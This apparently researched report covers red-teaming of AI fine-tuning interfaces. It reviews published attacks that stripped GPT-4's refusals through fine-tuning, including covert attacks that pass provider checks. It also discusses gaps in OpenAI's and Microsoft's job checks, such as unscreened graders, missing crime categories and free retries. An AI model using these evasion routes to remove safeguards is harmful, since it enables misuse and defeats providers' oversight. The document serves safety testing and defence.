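# Red-teaming fine-tuning interfaces before the release of frontier models

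## Fine-tuning interfaces and what it means to test them

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Companies use it to get a house style, a fixed output format or better performance on a narrow task. They can't fine-tune most of the strongest commercial language models on their own machines, because the developers don't release the weights. Several developers have therefore offered a fine-tuning interface, a service (or API) that lets customers upload data and use a model fine-tuned on it. The provider does the training and keeps the fine-tuned model on its own computers.

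Those weights also determine which requests the model refuses. Before release, a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud, and further training can undo that, whether or not the customer wants it to. Even if the developer has tested the original model for months, it has not tested the variants that customers will make from it. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that OpenAI's moderation of its interface let some harmful fine-tuning through, and they urged leading AI companies to red-team such interfaces thoroughly before opening them to the public. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures.

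OpenAI is phasing out one large interface, its self-serve fine-tuning service. It closed the service to new organisations on May 7, 2026, narrowed access again on July 2, and will stop taking new jobs on January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies pairs of prompts and desired answers. Training adjusts the weights to make each desired answer more probable after its prompt, by lowering the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over the customer's examples. It doesn't take much data. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the minimum is ten examples, the company sees improvements with 50 to 100, and a job may take minutes or hours.

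Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed answers with a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on all of them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be as simple as a check for an exact word, or it can be another language model with a marking scheme. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* notes that if the model never succeeds at a task, there is nothing to reward and the model doesn't improve. The method strengthens what the model can already sometimes do. Customers also express part of their intention through the grader instead of the data, so a provider that screens only the prompts will miss that part.

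### One job from upload to use

A hypothetical pest-control firm wants a model to draft replies to emails. It has 600 old emails with the answers its staff sent. Most are about appointments and wasps, but a few dozen are about how much rat poison to put down or what to do if the dog finds it.

The firm uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job. The provider's software then checks the examples for content that breaks its rules. The rat-poison emails are hard to screen because a filter strict enough to catch a poisoner's question may also catch one from a worried dog owner. If too much of the file looks harmful, the provider can stop the job at this point, as Microsoft does.

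If the data pass, training begins, and the provider can alter it. It can mix in examples of good refusals, drop suspect examples, or suppress internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted concept. *Antibody* (2026) describes one such design, in which the provider controls the whole training process, holds its own set of harmful prompts paired with refusals, and reduces the effect of harmful examples on the weights.

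When fine-tuning produces a new model, the provider asks it test questions before the customer can use it, counts the harmful answers and blocks the model if there are too many. OpenAI sets a separate pass mark for each of 13 categories of harm. It also screens the partial models that customers get by pausing a job, since a check on the final model alone would miss a more harmful one saved halfway.

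The firm then calls its model by name through the provider's ordinary API. The provider can filter requests and answers and suspend the account.

A provider controls four points where it can place a safeguard (anything intended to stop harmful use): data screening, training, the check of the finished model, and monitoring in use. *Surgery* (2026) assigns the provider complete responsibility for the tuned model's safety, because the model stays on the provider's infrastructure and customers reach it only through an API.

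### Why refusals can disappear

Even if the firm's 600 emails contain nothing harmful, the tuned model may refuse less often than the original did. Researchers call training on harmless data like this benign fine-tuning. Data screening isn't enough on its own because a filter for harmful text would find nothing to flag in the emails.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects the main explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training: safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer, it sits in a small fraction of the weights, and a model tends to revert towards the habits of its much longer original training.

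In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network the change happens. They took models that refused nearly every request in a standard set of harmful prompts and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%.

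To explain the gap, they measured the sensitivity of each block of weights, meaning how much a small change in the weights would alter the probability of a given answer. They used the Fisher information matrix, whose largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Before safety training, that direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, against 27% for science questions, so refusal depends on fewer directions. After the harmless fine-tuning, sensitivity in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

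Guo and colleagues then examined the model's internal state at each layer as it processed a harmful prompt. The refusal signal was still present and still grew towards the output, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. When they copied internal states between the original and the tuned model, the final layer had the strongest effect on which signal dominated. This suggests that the tuned model keeps what it learned about harmful requests, but that this knowledge no longer determines its answer. The ease of repair is consistent with this explanation. A few safety examples restored refusals, and even forcing the answer to open like a refusal, with no retraining, cut the attack success rate by 50%.

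According to an older theory, fine-tuning breaks refusals because a minority of outlier examples change the weights in ways that oppose the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a set chosen without regard to conflict. All three sets broke refusals to a similar degree. Outliers may be enough to cause this damage, but removing them won't reliably prevent it.

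*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a competing explanation, a mathematical theory of how training changes a model's weights. In this theory, training on an unrelated task at first moves the weights at right angles to the directions that safety depends on, so the first steps look harmless. The curvature of the training objective then bends the path into those directions. Early in training, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the length of a job would multiply the lower bound on damage by sixteen.

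The two accounts differ on the mechanism, and it isn't obvious which one describes the largest commercial models, since measurements like those of Guo and colleagues require access to the weights. Both lead to much the same advice for testers, which is to include harmless jobs of different sizes, because a short trial could pass where a long job fails. Defenses should also be tested at different sizes. Guo and colleagues found that training only a small add-on to the weights, or steering training away from highly sensitive regions, reduced the early damage but protected less as the data grew.

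### Who can cause harm

The most obvious attacker is a malicious customer who wants a capable model without refusals. In the threat model of *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the attacker can upload data and start a job but cannot touch the weights, the training objective or the optimisation. This fits supervised fine-tuning well but reinforcement fine-tuning less well, because a customer who writes the grader writes part of the objective.

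A careless customer makes a model unsafe without meaning to. The pest-control firm would be a careless customer if its old emails included a few dangerous answers that nobody reread, or if benign fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals and nobody checked. Harm becomes possible when the firm puts the model on its public website and a visitor discovers that it will answer dangerous questions. Bowen and colleagues treat imperfect curation as a separate threat. Their example is a company that wants a politically balanced news editor but unknowingly trains it on lopsided articles. Such training data need not break any content rule.

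A third party can also plant data in an honest customer's training set, for example by tampering with 2,000 extra emails that the firm buys from a contractor. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this attacker as a malicious contributor who can alter a fraction of the data but has no access to the training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call manipulation of training data the most common assumption in the research literature and list it separately from attacks by someone who holds an account on the interface.

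The separation is useful because the safeguards don't cover all three people equally. Identity checks and account bans may deter the malicious customer, but they do little about carelessness and nothing about planted data, where the account holder is a victim. A provider that has tested only against malicious customers has not tested for carelessness or planted data.

### What the provider can see

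A fine-tuning interface sits between two more familiar ways of giving people a model.

| Kind of access | What the user can change | What the developer can inspect | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | The text sent to a fixed model | Prompts and answers | Filter answers, patch the model, close accounts |
| Fine-tuning interface | The weights, indirectly, through data and sometimes a grader | The data, the model before and after training, then prompts and answers | All of the above, and block the job or withdraw the tuned model |
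| Open-weight model | Everything | Nothing after the download | Nothing about copies already taken |

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) advise testers to assume that an attacker will fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and retrain), since a few rounds of training are generally enough to break its safeguards. A fine-tuning interface gives users some of the same ability to retrain a model, but the provider monitors their use of it.

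A provider's best asset is its ability to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) starts from the fact that a provider holds the training data, the original model and the tuned one, and can therefore examine what a particular job changed. Prompting alone offers no such comparison. How useful the comparison is depends on the attacker. In a covert attack, malicious fine-tuning is designed so that neither the data nor ordinary tests of the model look harmful, and a provider can hold all the evidence and still not recognise it.

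### Testing the service and checking the job

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* defines red-teaming broadly, as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants testers to examine the full system, including data and applications, and to test again after fixes are made. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red-teaming more briefly, as people or AI exploring a new system's potential risks in a structured way.

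In fine-tuning, the full system consists of the upload page, the filters, the training, the check of the finished model, the monitoring and the account rules. An interface test is red-teaming of that whole system before it opens to customers. A job check is the automatic check of one customer's data and resulting model before that customer can use the model. In an interface test, red-teamers try to get past the job check, much as an airport inspector might try to carry a banned item past the scanner. A company can truthfully report that it checks every job without knowing how often a determined person gets through.

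Testing safeguards is also different from testing capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the order that the Forum's members typically follow. The developer first assesses whether the model could substantially help someone do severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. If it could, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether they work. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity exercise, a case study in the paper, was a capability test. Experts spent more than 150 hours with the model, using an interface without the usual monitoring, and Anthropic taught them how to get around the model's refusals. The safeguards would have interfered with the exercise, which was meant to measure the model's knowledge.

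Testing a fine-tuning interface means finding out both whether its safeguards hold and what the model can do after fine-tuning. If the safeguards fail, only the model's capabilities limit the harm it can do, and fine-tuning may increase them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the opening of a fine-tuning API among the changes to a released system that may justify new tests, because it gives users a new way to draw out capabilities.

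### Choices in designing an interface test

There is no standard test for fine-tuning interfaces, so whoever designs one has to make several choices, and readers of the results need to know what those choices were.

Testers must first choose which version of the model to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Testing an early model without protections reveals its raw risks but not the safety of the product. A late version with protections is closer to the product, but may still lack the enforcement and response of a live service. Testing can cover everything only once the service is live, when the public is already using it. For fine-tuning, pre-release testing mostly misses monitoring in use, which is hard to rehearse without real customers.

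One way around the problem is to test more than one version. Microsoft did this before launching Bing Chat, according to the Frontier Model Forum. More than 20 specialists probed the raw GPT-4 model, and later more than 50 tested the product with its protections in place, in weekly rounds. The later group worked from a list of known risks and still found new ones. Wang and colleagues also suggest testing each safeguard separately, because a strong one can hide a weak one, and two that catch exactly the same things may be no better than one. For a fine-tuning interface, that means running some jobs with the data screening off to see what the check of the finished model catches by itself.

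How strong an attacker testers can imitate depends on their access and budget: whether they know how the filters work, whether they may open several accounts or write their own graders, and how many jobs they can run. Fine-tuning is slow compared with prompting. A tester who runs three-hour jobs continuously, one at a time, finishes 56 in a week, while someone typing prompts could try thousands. Wang and colleagues rightly point out that real attackers on a closed service don't have unlimited attempts either, because the provider may notice and ban them. Still, a provider learns little about a patient, well-funded attacker from a test that allows only ten jobs.

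The AI Security Institute tests models in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier leads to the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. Tests with manual work and new attack strategies take another one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. These figures are for testing models in general, but a test of a fine-tuning interface must also fit the training time for every trial job into the same schedule.

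The harms to cover should follow from a threat model. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking, for each area of testing, what the risks are, who they affect and who poses them. For a fine-tuning interface, the risks may come from a malicious customer, a careless one or someone who plants data. A list of harms limited to weapons and hacking would miss cases like the pest-control firm's chatbot.

Pass criteria are worth writing down before anyone sees a result. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins by asking developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, against which actors and under what assumptions. The criteria for an interface need at least two limits, one on how much harmful behaviour may get through and one on the false positive rate, the share of harmless jobs that a check wrongly flags. Even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged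 jobs are harmless. If ten of 10,000 jobs are malicious, a check that catches half of them at a false positive rate of 1% flags five malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the five could have done and on whether a person reviews the flags.

Red-teaming also captures risks at only one moment, so its results go out of date as models change. OpenAI lists this first among its limits. The provider needs to test again after making fixes or introducing a new base model, a new training method such as reinforcement fine-tuning, or a higher cap on upload size. OpenAI also warns that the findings can help an attacker, so the provider has to decide who may read them. This warning applies to fine-tuning because a full account of a successful test job would also serve as instructions for repeating it.

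The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Security Institute both leave it to the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and so whether to open the interface. The Institute also wants the developer to write out a justification, show it to relevant outsiders for criticism and, where possible, publish a redacted version. It doesn't offer its own tests as a certificate of safety because it considers the science too young.

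## Case reports from outside tests of GPT-4 fine-tuning

In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI had to decide who could fine-tune GPT-4, which was initially its strongest model. While it still restricted access, it let outside researchers attack the service, and two teams published their results. A third group, using API credits from OpenAI, later checked whether the first team's attack still worked. These papers describe the best-documented tests of a fine-tuning interface. OpenAI's announcements from the same period describe who had access and which safeguards the company said it was using.

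### GPT-4 before customers could fine-tune it

OpenAI tested GPT-4 at length before releasing it in March 2023. It brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education, to look for dangerous behaviour. They tested early versions with few protections and later ones with more, and OpenAI ran further rounds of testing as it added safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's public account of these tests, puts custom fine-tuning "explicitly out of scope". That was reasonable in March 2023, because customers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 yet, but it meant that nobody could later rely on the results for customers' fine-tuned versions.

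OpenAI wrote that the exercise did not cover all risks. It also acknowledged a bias in its choice of experts, who typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and often had advanced degrees or industry experience.

Nathan Labenz, one of the original GPT-4 red-teamers, recalled in *Exploitable by Default*, an interview episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the testers had no fine-tuning access. He tried several kinds of misuse through prompts alone and sent OpenAI a short memo about a possible attack that combined fine-tuning with code. Measuring the risk of that attack would have required running training jobs.

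### The launch of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning

In August 2023, after a private beta, OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and weaker model than GPT-4, and promised fine-tuning for GPT-4 that autumn. In the announcement, OpenAI described one kind of safeguard, screening training data. To preserve the original model's safety features, the company ran each customer's file through its Moderation API, an existing classifier for harmful text, and then through a second moderation system built on GPT-4.

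This kind of screening can stop a customer who uploads an openly harmful file, but it can't prevent a model from losing refusals through benign fine-tuning. A check of the finished model could catch that loss, but OpenAI's safety statement didn't mention one. The statement also included no figures, so readers couldn't tell how many harmful files the screening missed or how many harmless ones it blocked.

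Fine-tuning was cheap enough to repeat many times. In OpenAI's example, training a model on a file of 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for three passes cost $2.40. A tester or an attacker with $100 could have run 41 such jobs.

OpenAI released GPT-4 fine-tuning that autumn only as an experiment. *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), dated November 6, said that developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 could apply for access as "quality and safety" improved. It also gave a commercial reason for going slowly: in early results, fine-tuning had improved GPT-4 much less than it had improved GPT-3.5.

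### 56 harmful answers out of 59

That month, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, reported a test of the restricted service. The team, from the University of Illinois and Stanford, ran it as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI. OpenAI had taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Other researchers had just removed refusals from GPT-3.5 and from an open-weight model, but it was still possible that the strongest model would be more resistant.

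The testers had roughly the same access as an ordinary customer. They could upload pairs of prompts and answers and choose how many times training went through the data, but they couldn't see the weights or change any other setting.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples, then gave the original and tuned models the same 59 new requests that broke OpenAI's usage rules. The original model answered 4 of them harmfully (6.8%), and the tuned model answered 56 harmfully (94.9%).

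Fifty-nine requests is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be luck. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of harmful answers is 86% to 98% for the tuned model and 3% to 16% for the original. The sample is too small for finer questions, such as whether the tuned model still refused one type of request more than another. For example, if five of the 59 requests had been about weapons, even five harmful answers out of five would be compatible with a true rate not much above one half.

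One author generated the answers and only one other graded them, as fully harmful, partially harmful or not harmful. An answer was partially harmful if the model complied with the request but also tried to talk the user out of it, and the team counted these answers as failures of the safeguard. The grading was single-blind, which normally means the grader doesn't know which model wrote an answer. But the grader could often have guessed, because most of the original GPT-4's answers were the same one-sentence refusal.

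A second person grading the answers would have shown how much the counts depended on one person's judgement. But the main finding could hold despite many grading errors. If 20 of the 56 answers marked harmful had been harmless, the tuned model would still have given 36 harmful answers, nine times as many as the original model.

The original model's four harmful answers weren't very alarming. They were an article promoting gambling, tax advice, and emails promoting a multi-level marketing scheme and payday loans. Zhan and colleagues thought it was unclear whether three of the four requests broke OpenAI's rules, so the original model may have been somewhat safer than 6.8% suggests. The test was also broad, counting an answer about payday loans as much as one about a weapon.

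The 59 requests came from the same pool as the training prompts, so they were a fairly easy test of whether the damage would extend to other requests. The team therefore wrote 16 more on complex and potentially more dangerous subjects, including malware and theft. The tuned model answered 10 directly and the other six after the testers added a prompting attack, which did not work on the original GPT-4. Testing fine-tuning and prompting separately would have missed those six.

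Neither set of requests measured how much damage the answers could do. An answer counted as harmful if the grader judged it useful for the request, and nobody tried to follow the instructions in the answers.

Removing GPT-4's refusals did little harm to its abilities. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 82.0% before fine-tuning and 81.3% after. The largest drop across five benchmarks was three percentage points, on a test of common-sense reasoning. The original GPT-3.5 scored 69.0% on MMLU, so an attacker would get a clearly better model by fine-tuning GPT-4 than by fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

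Zhan and colleagues estimated that someone could repeat all this for under $245, with about $180 going to data preparation and $63 to training. The training figure was a guess because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so the team assumed 30 times the price for GPT-3.5. Even if the total is off by a good deal, an individual could still afford it.

### The filter and the second check

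Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI what they had found, and OpenAI added safeguards. When the team ran its method again, OpenAI was filtering out some harmful prompts, which made the attack harder, but the team's 340 examples still got through. Without the second run, readers would have had no reason to doubt that the safeguards worked.

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, reported that OpenAI's system now flagged and blocked the Illinois team's data. The FAR AI team's own attacks on the same service still worked, some with as few as 15 harmful examples. The paper appeared in December, so reports of the original flaw, the partial fix, the working block and the new flaws all came out within about two months.

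OpenAI may have made its filter better at recognising harmful data in general, or only data very similar to the file it blocked. Testing the same file again wouldn't show which. A tester would need new harmful files that OpenAI's engineers hadn't seen, and harmless ones to measure the false positive rate.

Adam Gleave, FAR AI's founder and one of the paper's authors, told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that a provider has to tolerate some flagged material to avoid turning away too many customers, and that an attacker can try to stay under the limit. Gleave didn't know where OpenAI had set the limit.

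In their accompanying post, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), the FAR AI team asked developers to evaluate the safety of new features thoroughly before deploying them. Their results are a good reason to do so, and not to rely on a single round of tests. OpenAI had already worked with another outside team on this interface and responded to its findings, but FAR AI still found exploits.

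### Counting the flaws that testers miss

The FAR AI results show that flaws remained after the first test, but not how many. Gleave told Labenz that finding some kind of vulnerability was pretty easy, because even if a tester got nowhere for a day, there were always other attacks to try. Gleave also said that the team had left some failed attacks out of its publications.

Researchers normally report the attacks that worked and omit those that failed, so their papers are a poor basis for estimating a success rate. A team that reports four working attacks may have tried five or 50. A service that stopped one of five attacks is much less secure than one that stopped 46 of 50, but the papers would report four successful attacks in both cases.

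A method biologists use to count animals can also estimate how many flaws testers miss. Suppose two teams independently test the same version of a service. Each finds ten flaws, and five of the flaws are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. The total would then be about 20. The teams have found 15 between them, so about five would remain.

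The calculation wrongly assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so its estimate is too low when both teams find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. It also needs complete lists from two teams working on the same version. The GPT-4 papers don't provide these, because OpenAI changed its filters between the two tests and the FAR AI team left out failed attempts. A company could get such lists by giving two outside teams access in the same week and asking both to log every job.

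### Ninety days' notice

The second team with early access came from the University of California, Berkeley, and MIT. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuning attack could remove GPT-4's safeguards while passing the kinds of checks providers commonly use.

OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4 fine-tuning and API credits through its external red-teaming programme. They worked closely with the company during the research and gave it more than 90 days' notice before making the results public. When the paper appeared, OpenAI still limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners, so readers couldn't just sign up and repeat the attack.

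Security researchers have long given software companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it, typically a few weeks to a few months, according to Gleave. This works well when engineers can write a patch, but Gleave doubted that it would work as well for AI, where a fix may require a new training run or a research advance and could take years.

Unlike Zhan and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues did not report a fix, and they relied on the restricted access for protection in the meantime. Restricting access is a sensible safeguard, but it ends when the restriction is lifted, and the published attack will still be available to anyone who wants to try it. A provider therefore needs to rerun the old attacks before opening the service to everyone.

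The paper also proposed a more lasting version of the restriction. Companies could limit fine-tuning of models far more capable than the best open-weight ones, for example by offering it only to trusted partners whose use they monitor. This would concentrate the limits where they help most, since an attacker loses little when a company closes an interface to a model if an open-weight model is at least as capable.

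Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's external red-teaming, list independence as a benefit because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Both teams here were only partly independent, since OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. Both still published results that embarrassed the company, which is a good sign. But outsiders can't tell whether other teams had access and found nothing, or found something and never published it.

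Invited testers also cannot test account checks well. OpenAI knew who these researchers were and wanted them to attack the service, so their success is weak evidence of how long a stranger would have kept an account.

### How access widened

OpenAI's announcements and the researchers' remarks give the following record.

| Date | Model | Who could fine-tune it | Safeguards OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|---|
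| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Developers generally | Screening of training data |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Selected developers, in an experimental programme | None specified |
| 2024, when Halawi and colleagues published | GPT-4 | Trusted commercial partners | No new announcement |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | All developers on paid plans | Automated safety tests of tuned models, monitoring of use |
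| Later in 2024 | GPT-4o, with images | All developers on paid plans | The same |

Access widened on August 20, 2024, when OpenAI let any paying developer fine-tune GPT-4o, a newer model (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, described GPT-4o as OpenAI's best model. The firm also listed the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Halawi and colleagues had attacked, among the models available for fine-tuning, but didn't specify who could fine-tune it. It is therefore unclear when, or whether, fine-tuning of the original GPT-4 opened to everyone.

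Fine-tuning had also become cheaper than Zhan and colleagues had assumed. They had trained on 87,743 tokens, and their $63 estimate corresponds to three passes through the data. On GPT-4o, three passes through a file of that size would have cost about $6.60. For the first five weeks they would have been free, because OpenAI gave every organisation a daily allowance of a million training tokens. With the price this low and no waiting list, the filters and other checks were by then the only real obstacles to an attacker.

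OpenAI's short safety statement for GPT-4o covered more than the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The company now continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. OpenAI did not publish the pass marks, the results or an account of any red-teaming with the announcement.

It did describe tests with a handful of trusted partners over the previous couple of months. It gave two examples, both commercial successes. One partner had built a software engineering assistant that set a record on a coding benchmark, and another had come first in a ranking for database queries. Partners like these can find bugs and show that a product is useful, but they have no reason to try to make it dangerous.

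OpenAI's acknowledgements for GPT-4o include Eric Wallace, who co-wrote the paper by Halawi and colleagues. This is one hint that the outside research reached the people behind the launch. Wallace knew the attack in detail and contributed to the release in some way, but OpenAI didn't explain what he did or whether the service changed as a result.

When OpenAI later let customers fine-tune GPT-4o on images as well as text, it again opened the feature to all paid plans and repeated the same brief statement about automated tests and monitoring. Attackers could now hide harmful material in images too, so the filters also had to check those. A new test of the interface would have been reasonable, but the announcement's safety statement didn't mention one.

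### Whether the tests changed anything

OpenAI had promised GPT-4 fine-tuning for autumn 2023 but was still restricting access when Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. Safety concerns raised by red-teaming, poor results from fine-tuning, or both could explain the restriction. OpenAI had said in November 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-4 brought disappointing improvements, which may have given it less reason to hurry the release. OpenAI hasn't published the discussions that would settle the question.

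The evidence that outside testing influenced OpenAI is stronger for the filter. Zhan and colleagues reported a specific flaw, OpenAI responded with new safeguards, and its system later blocked the data from their test. The test very probably contributed to that change, though OpenAI might have strengthened the filter anyway, because other researchers had published similar attacks on GPT-3.5 at about the same time.

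Few people could fine-tune GPT-4 in late 2023, so few could have used the attack on it. The fix would have prevented harm mainly later, if the improved filter carried over to GPT-4o and stopped people who would otherwise have succeeded. To estimate how much harm it prevented, one would need to know how many harmful files OpenAI's filter rejected after August 2024 and how many of those the old filter would have accepted. A company could measure this by running both filters on the same uploads.

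### Later exercises

In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed OpenAI system cards that described red-teaming for GPT-4, its image features, the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The list included none for a fine-tuning service. It also omitted the work by Zhan and Halawi and their colleagues, which both teams described as part of OpenAI's red-teaming, so the lack of a card doesn't prove that OpenAI had stopped testing these services. Without a card, the public learned about the tests of GPT-4 fine-tuning from the researchers' papers.

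Outside researchers kept testing the service after it opened. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), also from FAR AI, appeared in October, two months after GPT-4o fine-tuning became generally available. Such tests can lead to fixes, but they come too late to inform the decision to open the service.

OpenAI has continued to give outsiders early access to other products. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI, early access helped CAISI's experts understand how the system was built, and they later red-teamed the released version. A similar arrangement would suit a fine-tuning interface, because testers need time to learn how the filters, training and final checks work together.

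No later published test of this kind has turned up for a fine-tuning interface, from OpenAI or any other company. Companies may well have run such tests without publishing them.

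## What company documents and rules say about testing

Companies that sell fine-tuning publish far more about their checks on individual jobs than about tests of the whole service. OpenAI and Microsoft explain what they look for in a customer's data and in the finished model, mainly so that customers can work out why a job failed. An outsider can learn from these explanations which harms each company screens for, but not how much gets past the checks.

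### OpenAI's check of each tuned model

OpenAI checks a finished model for 13 categories of harm. Eight cover hate, threats, violence, self-harm and sexual content, with separate categories for some of the worst forms, such as sexual content involving children. The other five cover instructions for illicit acts, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, propaganda, and two grades of sensitive data.

Some of the definitions are clear enough for an outsider to apply. A question about how to shoplift, for example, belongs under illicit acts. Other definitions are nearly circular. The "advice" category covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies, so a reader can't tell from the definition whether a reckless answer about medication would count.

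When OpenAI blocks a model, it tells the customer which categories the model failed. Honest customers need this to fix their training data. If the pest-control firm learned that its model had failed on illicit acts, for example, it would know to recheck its emails about rat poison. But a malicious customer also learns which part of the check they still have to evade.

OpenAI uses the same 13 categories for reinforcement fine-tuning. It also screens the training file (up to 50,000 examples) and the test file (up to 1,000). A customer can reuse an approved file without waiting for another screening, so someone could pair it with a new grader that rewards very different answers. OpenAI's guide describes screening for the two files but not for graders. If OpenAI doesn't screen graders, only the test of the finished model can catch a harmful grader, so an interface test should include harmful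 graders as well as harmful data.

A smaller question is whether OpenAI tests every checkpoint a customer can use. A supervised job produces a checkpoint, which is a usable model, after each pass through the data, and the customer can use the last three. OpenAI screens partial models from paused jobs, but for other jobs it describes testing only the resulting model after the job is complete. It may well test every checkpoint, and a tester with access could find out in an afternoon.

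OpenAI doesn't present the check as sufficient. It tells customers to run their own evaluations before they put a tuned model into production.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks it runs when customers fine-tune GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and it stops the job if it finds anything above a set level of severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up custom content filters for their other work.

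Microsoft's documentation for its general safety-evaluation tool describes simulated conversations in more detail. One copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned for the purpose, attacks the customer's application, and another labels each answer as very low, low, medium or high risk. The job check uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics, so it probably works similarly. Unlike human red-teaming, automated attacks are cheap enough to run on every job. But an attacker and a judge built from the same model may share blind spots, and in this case the tuned model may share them too.

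Microsoft runs the check in a private workspace for each customer and records only whether the model can be deployed. This protects customers' data, but it also means that when Microsoft learns of a new kind of failure, it can't search old test answers for it and would have to test the models again.

The four categories leave a large gap because none covers instructions for crime. A tuned model that explained how to commit burglary or fraud, but wrote nothing violent, sexual, hateful or about self-harm, could pass Microsoft's check and fail OpenAI's. Microsoft might still catch those answers with filters while the model is in use. But the two companies have offered fine-tuning of several of the same models, so a malicious customer can choose whichever check is easier to pass.

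It is unclear what safety checks Microsoft runs on reinforcement fine-tuning. Its guide to the method covers graders, costs and training metrics in detail but describes no safety check. The company may still apply its usual one.

### Pass marks without numbers

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft tells customers how many test questions it uses, what the pass marks are or what share of jobs fail. These numbers matter because they help show how often a harmful model would pass. Suppose a check asks 100 questions in one category and blocks any model that answers more than five of them harmfully. A model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time would pass 92% of the time. One that did so 8% of the time would pass about 18% of the time. If each attempt used new questions, an attacker who submitted five models like the second would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

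Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail either check. This is fair to honest customers, but it also lets attackers keep trying for free unless the company limits attempts in some other way. An interface test should therefore measure how many failed jobs an account can have before anyone reviews the account, which the companies' guides don't cover.

A strict check can also block harmless models. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories, and the chances were independent, OpenAI would wrongly block 12% of harmless models. OpenAI reported in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that thousands of organisations had already trained hundreds of thousands of models. At that rate, it would block about 12,000 of every 100,000 harmless models. Customers would hardly have accepted that, so OpenAI presumably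 set its pass marks loosely enough to avoid it. Only OpenAI can tell how loose they are and how many harmful models they let through.

### Claude, Gemini and open-weight models

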